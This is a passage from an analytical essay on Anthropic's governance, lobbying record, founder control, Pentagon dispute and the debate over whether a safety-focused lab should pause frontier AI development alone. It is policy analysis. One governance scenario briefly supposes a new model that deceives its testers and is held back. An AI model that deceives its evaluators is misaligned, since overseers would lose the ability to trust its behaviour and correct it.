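On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Amodei published the second part of his essay on slowing down. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. But his five principles for a federal law are much stricter than the September draft. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

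1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do in September.
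4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei reversed Anthropic's position on the parts of the draft that had angered safety advocates most.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft bill, September | Amodei's principles, November |
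|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves | Need a government licence, unless an agency does the testing |
| Who blocks a model | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The government, through "a well-defined administrative process" |
| Grounds for blocking | A foreseeable, imminent risk above a fixed level of harm, from three listed causes | "An unacceptable risk to the public" |
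| What the government can block | Release or use | Release, and also training and use inside the company |
| Limits on the pace of AI progress | None | A speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace across the industry |

The power to block training and internal use would hurt Anthropic the most, because it could stop the company's research as well as its sales.

Some of the principles might still favour Anthropic. A cap on how quickly any company's models can improve would protect whoever is ahead. A waiting period only for models beyond the existing frontier would instead let slower companies catch up while the leader waited. Amodei has not given enough detail to show which he means. He also wants stricter controls on selling chips to China, no Chinese access to data centres outside China, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers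 of a better one. Those measures would hurt some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so an open-source developer could reasonably find them self-serving even if they also made the world safer.

Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it means what it says. The company has started work with embedded evaluators, adopted the 14-day wait, and delayed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

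If the delay is what it appears to be, two months is a far more serious sacrifice than two weeks. Outsiders have only the company's word that it would otherwise have started in November. Still, no law required the delay, and it is the kind of restraint that critics said Anthropic never showed.

The essay had little immediate effect in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, said that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and say they want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. A cynic could say that Amodei therefore risks little by asking for strict rules. He would risk more if the politics changed,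 because Anthropic's critics would quote his request back to him.

### How much of the charge holds up

From 2024 until September 2026, Anthropic fairly consistently supported laws that made companies publish what they were doing, and resisted letting officials intervene before harm was close. It put the word "imminent" in its own federal draft two years after California's lawmakers had narrowed SB 1047 in much the same way. This consistency is evidence against the idea that Anthropic changed its principles when its commercial interests changed, though the position was still convenient for a company that sells frontier models.

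"Lobbied to weaken AI safety bills" is therefore accurate for SB 1047. It is also a fair criticism on the federal draft, although Anthropic was promoting a weaker alternative to the FRONTIER Act, and no one has shown that it asked Obernolte and Trahan to weaken their draft. The evidence on the RAISE Act is thin. The charge is probably wrong on SB 53, because Anthropic publicly supported the bill while the White House and much of the industry opposed state regulation.

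Sacks's version has much less evidence to support it. Anthropic asked for the exemption that protects start-ups from SB 53 and asked California not to create a new regulator. Accelerationists who signed the statement because they believed Anthropic was using regulation to burden small rivals were relying on the weakest part of the case.

Anthropic's motives are harder to establish than its requests. The best evidence that the company put its own interests first is the September draft, which proposed to Congress a weak way to block dangerous models three months after Amodei publicly called for a strong one. The principles in his November essay would fix most of that, but Anthropic's lobbyists have so far given Congress the September text.

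## The charge that Anthropic is amassing power

The MisAnthropic Statement ends by urging people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but it doesn't specify what kind of power. Amodei's November principles would let the government stop a training run. Until Congress passes a law allowing that, whoever controls Anthropic decides whether to stop its training runs.

### What "power" could mean

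"Amassing power" could mean that Anthropic is trying to dominate the AI market, control the most capable AI, or gain influence over governments. It could also refer to the founders' control over the company.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) mainly uses "power" to mean control of the most capable AI. In its announcement, CAIS accused Anthropic, in a single phrase, of trying to "consolidate power" and of building self-improving AI, and Hendrycks complained about "dominance". The preamble to *The MisAnthropic Statement* is broader, because it mentions "commercial and political ambitions".

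The Future of Life Institute's press release from the same day, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says the signatories want to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Neither phrase is in the published statement. They may come from an earlier draft, in which case someone replaced two fairly specific accusations with a vaguer one that more people could sign.

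The signatories also disagree about Anthropic's motives. Tegmark says in the press release that AI companies endanger everyone "to enrich themselves" and that Anthropic is the guiltiest of them. Hendrycks thinks the company is sincere.

The accusation of market dominance is the weakest of these, since Anthropic has OpenAI and Google as close competitors. The evidence that it has wanted a lasting technical lead is better. The institute cites an investor presentation that leaked in 2023. According to TechCrunch's report at the time, Anthropic predicted in it that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That was a sales pitch, and so far the prediction looks wrong, but a company that believed it would have seen the race as a contest for permanent power. Anthropic also has political influence, as its lobbying shows, though that influence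 has not yet produced a federal law.

None of CAIS's three charges concerns the founders' control of Anthropic. The state officials who wrote to the company before the share sale cared more about this than CAIS did. The founders' control also matters to the other accusations, because the people who control Anthropic control its models and lobbying.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains what each class does.

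| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Any claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as ordinary shareholders | General matters, up to 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
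| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

The trust is the older of the two controlling bodies. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who helped design the trust, says that it grew out of the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees.

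The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its S-1. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made their name in AI research. That would be a serious weakness if they had to judge models themselves, but their main job is to choose directors.

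The founders' share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported beforehand that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah now hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing their 50.1%.

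A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so four people are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. Suppose two founders abstain, one has left and the remaining four split evenly. If 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of the Class F vote also goes in favour, and the proposal passes.

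The founders' control ends only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, so four could leave without ending it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says a majority of the continuing founders decides, so if only three were left, two people could apparently control 50.1% of the vote in one of the world's most valuable companies.

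The share sale also gave the founders more say over the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how directors were elected as of early October. Common shareholders elected the two Amodeis, investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected the rest. The founders now effectively choose all three directors not elected by the trust. This is the clearest evidence for the charge if "amass power" refers to control of the company.

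### If shareholders want a delayed model released

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model deceives its testers and holds the model back for three months. Anthropic's share price drops by a fifth, and several large funds demand that Anthropic release it.

They can't order one, because under Delaware law the board runs the company. They could propose a resolution, but even if every Class A share were voted for it, the founders could defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. They also can't replace the directors, because the trust and the founders together elect the whole board.

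Shareholders' other option is to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders who own at least $2 million of a listed company's stock can ask a court to enforce that duty. But courts give directors wide discretion if they are well informed and have no personal stake in the decision, and the law was written to allow decisions much like delaying a deceptive model for safety reasons.

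So the delay would probably survive, at least for a while. The funds could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and leave its staff poorer. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks this matters more than any vote. "The real constraint", she says, is that "Anthropic needs money" (quoted from The Verge in Tangermann (2026), *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

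The same rules protect a bad decision. If the founders wanted to release the deceptive model and shareholders wanted to delay it, perhaps because they feared lawsuits, the shareholders would lose that vote as well.

### If the founders and the trust disagree

Now suppose that the founders want to release the model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees can't simply forbid it, because Anthropic says in the S-1 that they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to work through the board:

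1. The trustees ask the four directors they elected to stop the release. Those directors owe their legal duties to Anthropic, not to the trustees, so they may refuse.
2. If they do, the trustees can remove them and elect others.
3. The new majority tells management to hold the model back, and can dismiss the chief executive if he won't.
4. The founders can respond by trying to dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven, plus a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

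Releasing a model takes far less time than replacing four directors, so the trustees would need early warning. They would also need a full board. loops notes that one of their four directors resigned in May and that they had not replaced him by October. This left the trust without a majority for about five months. Each side had three directors, and under the rules then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

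If the Class F share counts towards the shareholder majority, the seven founders could together dissolve the trust without anyone else's support. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School describes a scenario in which the founders need allies and join with employees to "neutralize" the trustees' control rights in a fight over whether to delay a model. In either case, any one founder could block the dissolution, although an ordinary vote needs only four of them.

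OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 suggests that written rules may not decide the outcome of a dispute over control. Its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. At Anthropic, trustees who blocked a lucrative model could face opposition from staff whom the share sale had made rich. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that so much new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". But hundreds of those employees signed the July letter on slowing down, so some of them might well side with the trustees.

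Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the trust's approval when the company cites its rivals' risks to justify going ahead with a dangerous model. This gives the trust something close to a direct veto, but the board can remove it by rewriting the policy.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law says he has not seen an "explicit mandate" in Anthropic's prospectus to send a decision about a dangerous model to the board. OpenAI has one, at least on paper. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of its nonprofit parent can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman still makes the initial decision, and many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, but the public can look up which body at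 OpenAI has the power to stop a release.

### A shield or a blank cheque

Anthropic argues that someone has to be able to put safety ahead of profit, and that most shareholders won't. Wise quotes the company's view that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founder control is also common. According to Jay Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

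Anthropic's version of founder control is unusual because the founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares and still control the general vote. In most founder-controlled companies, investors can at least hope that a founder with a fortune at stake will look after everyone's money, but Anthropic asks its investors to rely on the founders' character instead.

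Lipton says the trust and the founders are the ones "who actually have governance power", and that people must either trust them to balance society's interests or not. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, does "not have strong hopes" for the trust because it makes no day-to-day decisions. A former employee told The Verge that they did not believe the trust had "any meaningful power".

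Chaudhry works for an organisation whose leaders signed the statement, and the former employee is anonymous. Their doubts are still reasonable, because there is no well-known case of the trust stopping Anthropic from doing something its founders wanted. But "no meaningful power" overstates the point, because the trust can replace most of the board and so get a chief executive dismissed, and the founders could not overrule it by an ordinary vote.

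That also makes it wrong to say that the founders answer to nobody, because as executives they answer to a board on which the trust controls most of the seats. But they answer to almost no one as holders of the Class F share, since no shareholder, trustee or employee can take it away from them. The public has even less say, because people whom Anthropic's models might harm can't enforce the company's duty to consider them unless they also own enough shares.

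Oliver Hart, one of the signatories, argued in a 2017 paper with Luigi Zingales that companies should pursue what their shareholders want, including ethical aims, and that shareholders should vote on such choices. Anthropic agrees that profit is not everything but leaves the choice to its founders and trustees. Amodei himself seems uneasy about this. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a Chinese profile of the founders, recounts that when a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

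### The 80% pledge

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund.

The pledge is decent but not conclusive evidence against Tegmark's claim that the founders are in it for the money. Each founder would still keep $4 billion, and Huxiu reports that the founders can revoke the pledge. The pledge should also make it a little easier for them to delay a model. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million of that would be money they planned to keep. A founder who cares about the causes the other $1.6 billion would have funded may still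 mind losing it.

The founders' plan to give away their wealth does not answer Hendrycks, who never accused them of greed. The Class F share exists partly so that they can give away their wealth without giving up control. Large donors also have power. Together the seven founders would have about $112 billion to distribute, more than the endowment of the Gates Foundation. If even a small part of it went to AI safety, many of the groups best placed to criticise Anthropic would depend on its founders for money.

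### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's longest fight with the American government began over the company's request for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. These laws let the government exclude suppliers it considers a security risk.

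On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, AllMind notes. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

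Anthropic's supporters can point out that it took on the Pentagon, the most powerful customer in the world, over limits that earned it nothing. A company that simply wanted power would have given the Pentagon whatever it asked for and taken the contracts. Anthropic has also long warned that AI could concentrate power, including through mass surveillance, so it was acting on its own warning at a real cost.

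However, the limits were narrow. Tangermann writes that the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude in its war on Iran, a use that neither limit ruled out. Critics can also object that Anthropic set limits on autonomous weapons when an elected Congress could decide whether the army may use them. When a supplier decides instead, a few executives are making military policy, and someone who likes their choice this time may hate the next one. The government's lawyers and the MisAnthropic signatories want very different things, but both object to a private company keeping so much control over a technology that others depend on.

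Which side has the better argument depends largely on whether the Pentagon can buy something just as good elsewhere. A supplier is free to turn down a contract that three competitors could fulfill, but if Anthropic had the only model capable of some vital task, its refusal would amount to a veto over government policy. Anthropic has capable rivals today, so its refusal looks much more like an ordinary supplier's. But Amodei says that his strategy works best when Anthropic leads, and a growing lead would make its refusals more like vetoes.

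The dispute also shows that others still have power over Anthropic, since a single official was able to impose sanctions that it is still fighting in court. It is weaker evidence about the new share structure, because it began before the founders had their 50.1%, when outside investors still elected a director. The founders held firm without the extra votes, which counts in their favour but also makes it harder to argue that they needed them.

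## Whether a company that fears AI should stop building it alone

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. An ambulance driver who speeds through a red light knows the danger but usually has a good enough reason. Anthropic's warnings show that it knows AI is dangerous and considers the risk substantial. Whether the signatories can fairly call the company reckless therefore depends on its reason for building AI anyway.

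Anthropic says it continues to build AI because development will go on with or without it, and will be safer with it. The company made much the same argument in February, when it dropped its commitment to pause alone.

### The case for staying in the race

Amodei objects to the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, it matters a great deal who builds the most capable models.

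A careful company can lower the risk directly if it is ahead. Economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that precautions such as closer monitoring and delays require money and time, so a company can take them only if it has some market power and a lead over the companies at the back. If the leaders paused, he expects those companies to catch up and take bigger risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this did not affect his views.

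The race to the top is a less direct way to lower the risk, because it works through other companies' models. Amodei describes three ways it can happen. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its responsible practices to avoid losing recruits. Anthropic can also help the public oversee the whole industry by publishing detailed studies of the risks.

There is some evidence for this. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. However, a company can publish a safety framework without delaying any of its models, and it is much less clear that rivals would copy a practice that delayed their models by months.

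### Alexander's two plans

Scott Alexander defended a version of this strategy on 31 October 2026 in *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan for what to do if the race continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the three demands that Alexander attributes to its supporters:

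- AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect others to race on without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit those companies, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect other countries to continue.

Alexander isn't against a pause. His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global one. But he doubts that governments will agree to it, so he also wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, opposes Plan C but describes its steps clearly. According to Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, it goes like this:

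1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree to pause among themselves. If only one such company is at the front, it pauses alone.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

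A company with a five-month lead could spend nearly five months on safety and still finish first. Those months would probably be most useful just before it built dangerous models, because its researchers could study a model very close to them and use it to help with the work. If the company stopped today, it would use up its lead studying weaker models.

Alexander objects that SURA ruins Plan C for the sake of Plan A. If every careful company closed its laboratory and every worried employee resigned, the people left at the frontier would be the ones who worried least. Mowshowitz reports that Alexander thinks SURA even makes a global pause less likely.

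Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for a world without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander exaggerates the conflict between the plans, because warning politicians and persuading AI companies to take alignment seriously can each help both, though not equally. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C more than they hurt it, but admits the effect is uncertain.

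A bigger problem for Plan C is that the lead may be tiny. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use. In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, so a one-month lead would provide at most a twelfth of that time. AI models might do a year's research in that month, but people would then be relying on models they did not yet trust to make the next one trustworthy.

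The company would also have to recognise the critical moment and stop when its model was most valuable. Anthropic's current safety policy includes a similar duty, but it applies only while the company has a clear lead.

### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who signed the MisAnthropic Statement two weeks later, thought Alexander had chosen an easy target. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a limited, conditional pause. A laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making models more capable. It would move the staff who did this work to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. If the other laboratories did not pause too, it would start training again.

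Irving complains that Alexander argued against a version of the pause that its more thoughtful supporters don't defend, and he says Alexander admits this deep into his post. Alexander had once made a similar complaint. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America and China pause together, and an exasperating opponent keeps replying that a pause by America alone would let China win.

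Irving's pause is easier to arrange than a treaty because the company can define it for itself. It knows which of its teams train new models and which maintain old ones, so it can list the projects that will stop. Treaty negotiators would need a definition that worked for several companies with different structures, and each company would want one that spared its own best projects. Under Irving's pause, the company would pause first, using its own definition, then invite others to help improve it.

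Many people would prefer a company to promise that it will stop if its rivals do, which seems a smaller request because the company gives up nothing unless everyone else does too. Irving disagrees, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were willing to do, and companies rarely do that. The chief executives' posts of 12 September in favour of slower development illustrate his point. Even if each company had already promised to stop once the others were willing, its lawyers could have argued that the posts didn't prove willingness and that it should wait.

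Irving's own plan has a similar weakness, because the company would need to judge whether its rivals had joined in. A rival might cancel a large training run but continue hundreds of small experiments. A company that had already stopped would at least have given its rivals something definite to respond to, and it could resume if they did not join in.

How much a company would lose by pausing alone depends on how long it paused. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a leading company could lose its lead by pausing for three months. But it could keep selling its existing models and use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

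The effect of a pause depends heavily on which work it covers. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the rest of its research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate that this would therefore delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

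Lifland rates Anthropic's 14-day wait more highly. He estimates that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts concern a process nobody has observed, but they suggest that pausing only large training runs would achieve little, and that Irving's stricter version, which also covers small experiments, would achieve much more.

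### A worked comparison

Alexander and Irving disagree less about goals than about probabilities. Both would be glad to see every company pause. A simple calculation shows which probabilities matter, using four quantities:

- **r1** is the chance of catastrophe if the careful company keeps racing.
- **r2** is the chance of catastrophe if it stops and the others go on.
- **r0** is the chance of catastrophe if everyone pauses.
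- **q** is the chance that its decision to stop causes a general pause.

If the company stops, everyone pauses with probability q, and otherwise the others go on without it. The overall risk is therefore q × r0 + (1 − q) × r2. Stopping is better when this is smaller than r1. As long as r2 is larger than r0, that means:

q > (r2 − r1) / (r2 − r0)

The top of the fraction is the extra risk from stopping if nobody follows, and the bottom is how much safer the world becomes if the others do.

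For example, the risk might be 25% if the company races, 30% if it stops alone and 5% if everyone pauses. Stopping alone adds 5 percentage points, but if the others then pause too, the risk falls by 25 points, from 30% to 5%. The company should stop if it has more than a 20% chance (5 divided by 25) of bringing the others with it. Stopping would raise the overall risk to 27.5% if that chance were 10%, and lower it to 22.5% if it were 30%.

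If the company instead resumes when nobody follows, as Irving proposes, it loses a few weeks or months but stays in the race, so the risk after a failed pause might be 26% instead of 30%. The company then needs only a 1 in 21 chance of success, or about 5%. A limited pause could therefore be worth trying even if it is only about a quarter as likely to persuade the others.

A two-month pause by Anthropic might well be less persuasive than a permanent stop, which would be an extraordinary event, because rivals might wait out the pause. But rivals that kept building would gain only a short head start from a pause, whereas a permanent stop would rid them of a competitor for good.

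The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. All of the figures are illustrative.

| Case | r1 | r2 | r0 | Stop if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent stop | 25% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Pause that the company can reverse | 25% | 26% | 5% | About 5% |
| Careful company is far safer than its rivals | 20% | 40% | 5% | About 57% |
| AI is very dangerous whoever builds it | 80% | 82% | 10% | About 3% |
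| General pause soon breaks down | 25% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

### Which numbers the two sides dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. Roger Dearnaley defended the company in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only about 60% when anyone else does. Those are the risks of 20% and 40% in the table's third case.

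But Dearnaley's 80% applies only if Anthropic wins the race. If it races with a one-in-three chance of winning and doesn't change how the others behave, the overall risk is about 33%, not 20%. Stopping would then need only about a 19% chance of causing a general pause to be the better choice. The case for racing is therefore much stronger for a company that is well ahead or has already made its rivals more careful, which is another reason Anthropic's small lead matters.

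People who build AI are also badly placed to judge how much safer they are than their competitors. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they distrusted Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted it. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but each responded by adding another frontier laboratory to the race.

Pessimists such as Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence built by anyone soon would probably kill everyone, see little difference between Anthropic and its rivals. If the risk is about 80% whoever builds it, stopping adds almost no danger, and even a 3% chance that it leads to a general pause justifies it. Lifland also doubts that a careful company could make superintelligence safe in the time it has. He thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. His plan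 is close to Irving's, but for a whole country. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

The chance of a general pause is the hardest number to estimate, because no frontier laboratory has ever stopped in order to persuade the others. Supporters of SURA can point out that the chief executives endorsed a slower pace four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. But none of them announced a general halt, and Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind. If one researcher's resignation could draw that much attention, a halt by Anthropic would draw far more. Anthropic would also be taking up David Sacks's dare to the laboratories to slow down on their own. It is doubtful that President Trump would then restrain the others, given how much he wants to stay ahead of China.

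Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the formula. A company that sees, for example, a 25% risk of catastrophe thinks it will probably succeed, but it could still do better by stopping if that had a good enough chance of persuading the others to stop too. Amodei's refusal to stop makes sense only if he also thinks that chance is small, or that his rivals are much more dangerous than Anthropic. He calls a pause "infeasible", but his reasons are mostly about AI development as a whole rather than the limited experiment Irving proposes.

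### The right to impose the risk

Many people would object that the calculation treats a catastrophe Anthropic causes as no worse than one it fails to prevent. A deontologist, who believes that certain acts are wrong even when they lead to a better result, can accept every number above and still say that no company may expose billions of people to a 25% risk of death without asking them. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but he thinks a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

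Buterin's moral objection to Plan C is that any company or government convinced of its own good intentions can use the same argument for racing. He draws on Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, which praised methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest argument is such a method, because true claims are easier to support with evidence. Buterin puts Plan C in the same category as violence, which works equally well for either side. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three race, though each would be safer with an agreement.

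Alexander replied that he wanted the agreement too. He would like governments to agree on a mutual pause or, failing that, the most safety-minded companies to agree on one. He rejects the idea that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. Pace (2026) quotes his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't want any country to disarm while its enemies keep theirs.

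Ben Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Each analogy leaves out something important. Anthropic admits that its technology might kill everyone by accident, a risk that Ukraine's army does not pose. But Pace's example includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Alexander is arguing about what to do when no such government exists. If the American and Chinese governments could reliably stop every laboratory, Alexander would want them to do it.

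The Ukraine comparison is also weaker against Irving than against SURA. A laboratory that stops training for a month loses part of its lead but keeps its researchers, chips and existing models, whereas a country that stops fighting for that long may lose territory for good. Irving's proposal is more like a ceasefire with an expiry date, which a country at war might reasonably offer even if it doubted the enemy would accept.

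### Lost benefits and the speed of the race

A pause also delays whatever good AI can do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The calculation gives no weight to this delay. The delay would be worth it if a pause saved humanity from extinction, but someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may think the delay would do too much harm.

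Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would become permanent, arguing that progress depends on heavy investment and that investors who lose confidence may not return for a long time. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Katja Grace, who led the 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cited, finds this fear hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026), she compares it to a person on fire not wanting the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also thinks that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much. Her argument is convincing for a pause by one company, because its competitors would still be developing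 AI. It is less certain for a long global pause, after which the specialised factories and research teams might be hard to rebuild.

A company may also be able to pause convincingly only once. If Anthropic stopped next month and nobody followed, investors and staff might refuse to let it try again in 2028, when the models could be far more dangerous. That is a reason to save the attempt for later. But a company can always use that reason to put off a pause, and if AI models improve themselves quickly, it may realize too late that it should have paused.

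Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race could matter even more. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so an estimate of the risk after Anthropic stops should include any slowdown in the race as well as the loss of its most careful competitor. With Anthropic gone, OpenAI and Google might feel less pressure and spend longer on testing. If that lowered the risk in the example from 25% to 24%, Anthropic should stop even if it had no chance of persuading anyone to follow.

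If one company stopped building AI, its competitors might stop too, or they might hire its researchers, take over its customers and go faster. Outsiders can't easily tell which is more likely. The race began even though Anthropic held back the first Claude, which suggests that a quiet delay by one company may achieve little. That example is much weaker evidence about a public halt meant to persuade the others.

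## Essays on whether Anthropic lives up to its founders' ideals

Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong), who had signed the MisAnthropic Statement, published an essay on 19 November, the day after the statement came out. He asks what a careful company owes everyone else if it builds superintelligence when others will build it anyway. He does not claim to know whether it should. Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares answers that anyone who takes this on has "an even greater responsibility to do everything in your power" to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to.

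### A duty to change the circumstances

Soares's complaint about Anthropic resembles one that could be made about a surgeon who operates without anaesthetic because the field hospital has run out. The surgeon may well be right to operate, but the excuse looks much worse if the surgeon never asked anyone for more anaesthetic, and worse still if the hospital pays by the operation. Soares similarly asks whether earning billions of dollars from building superintelligence changes the morality of building it.

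Under a similar rule in the Model Penal Code, a person may break the law to prevent a greater harm, but can lose that defence if their own recklessness helped bring about the emergency. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic is partly responsible for the race it says it can't stop.

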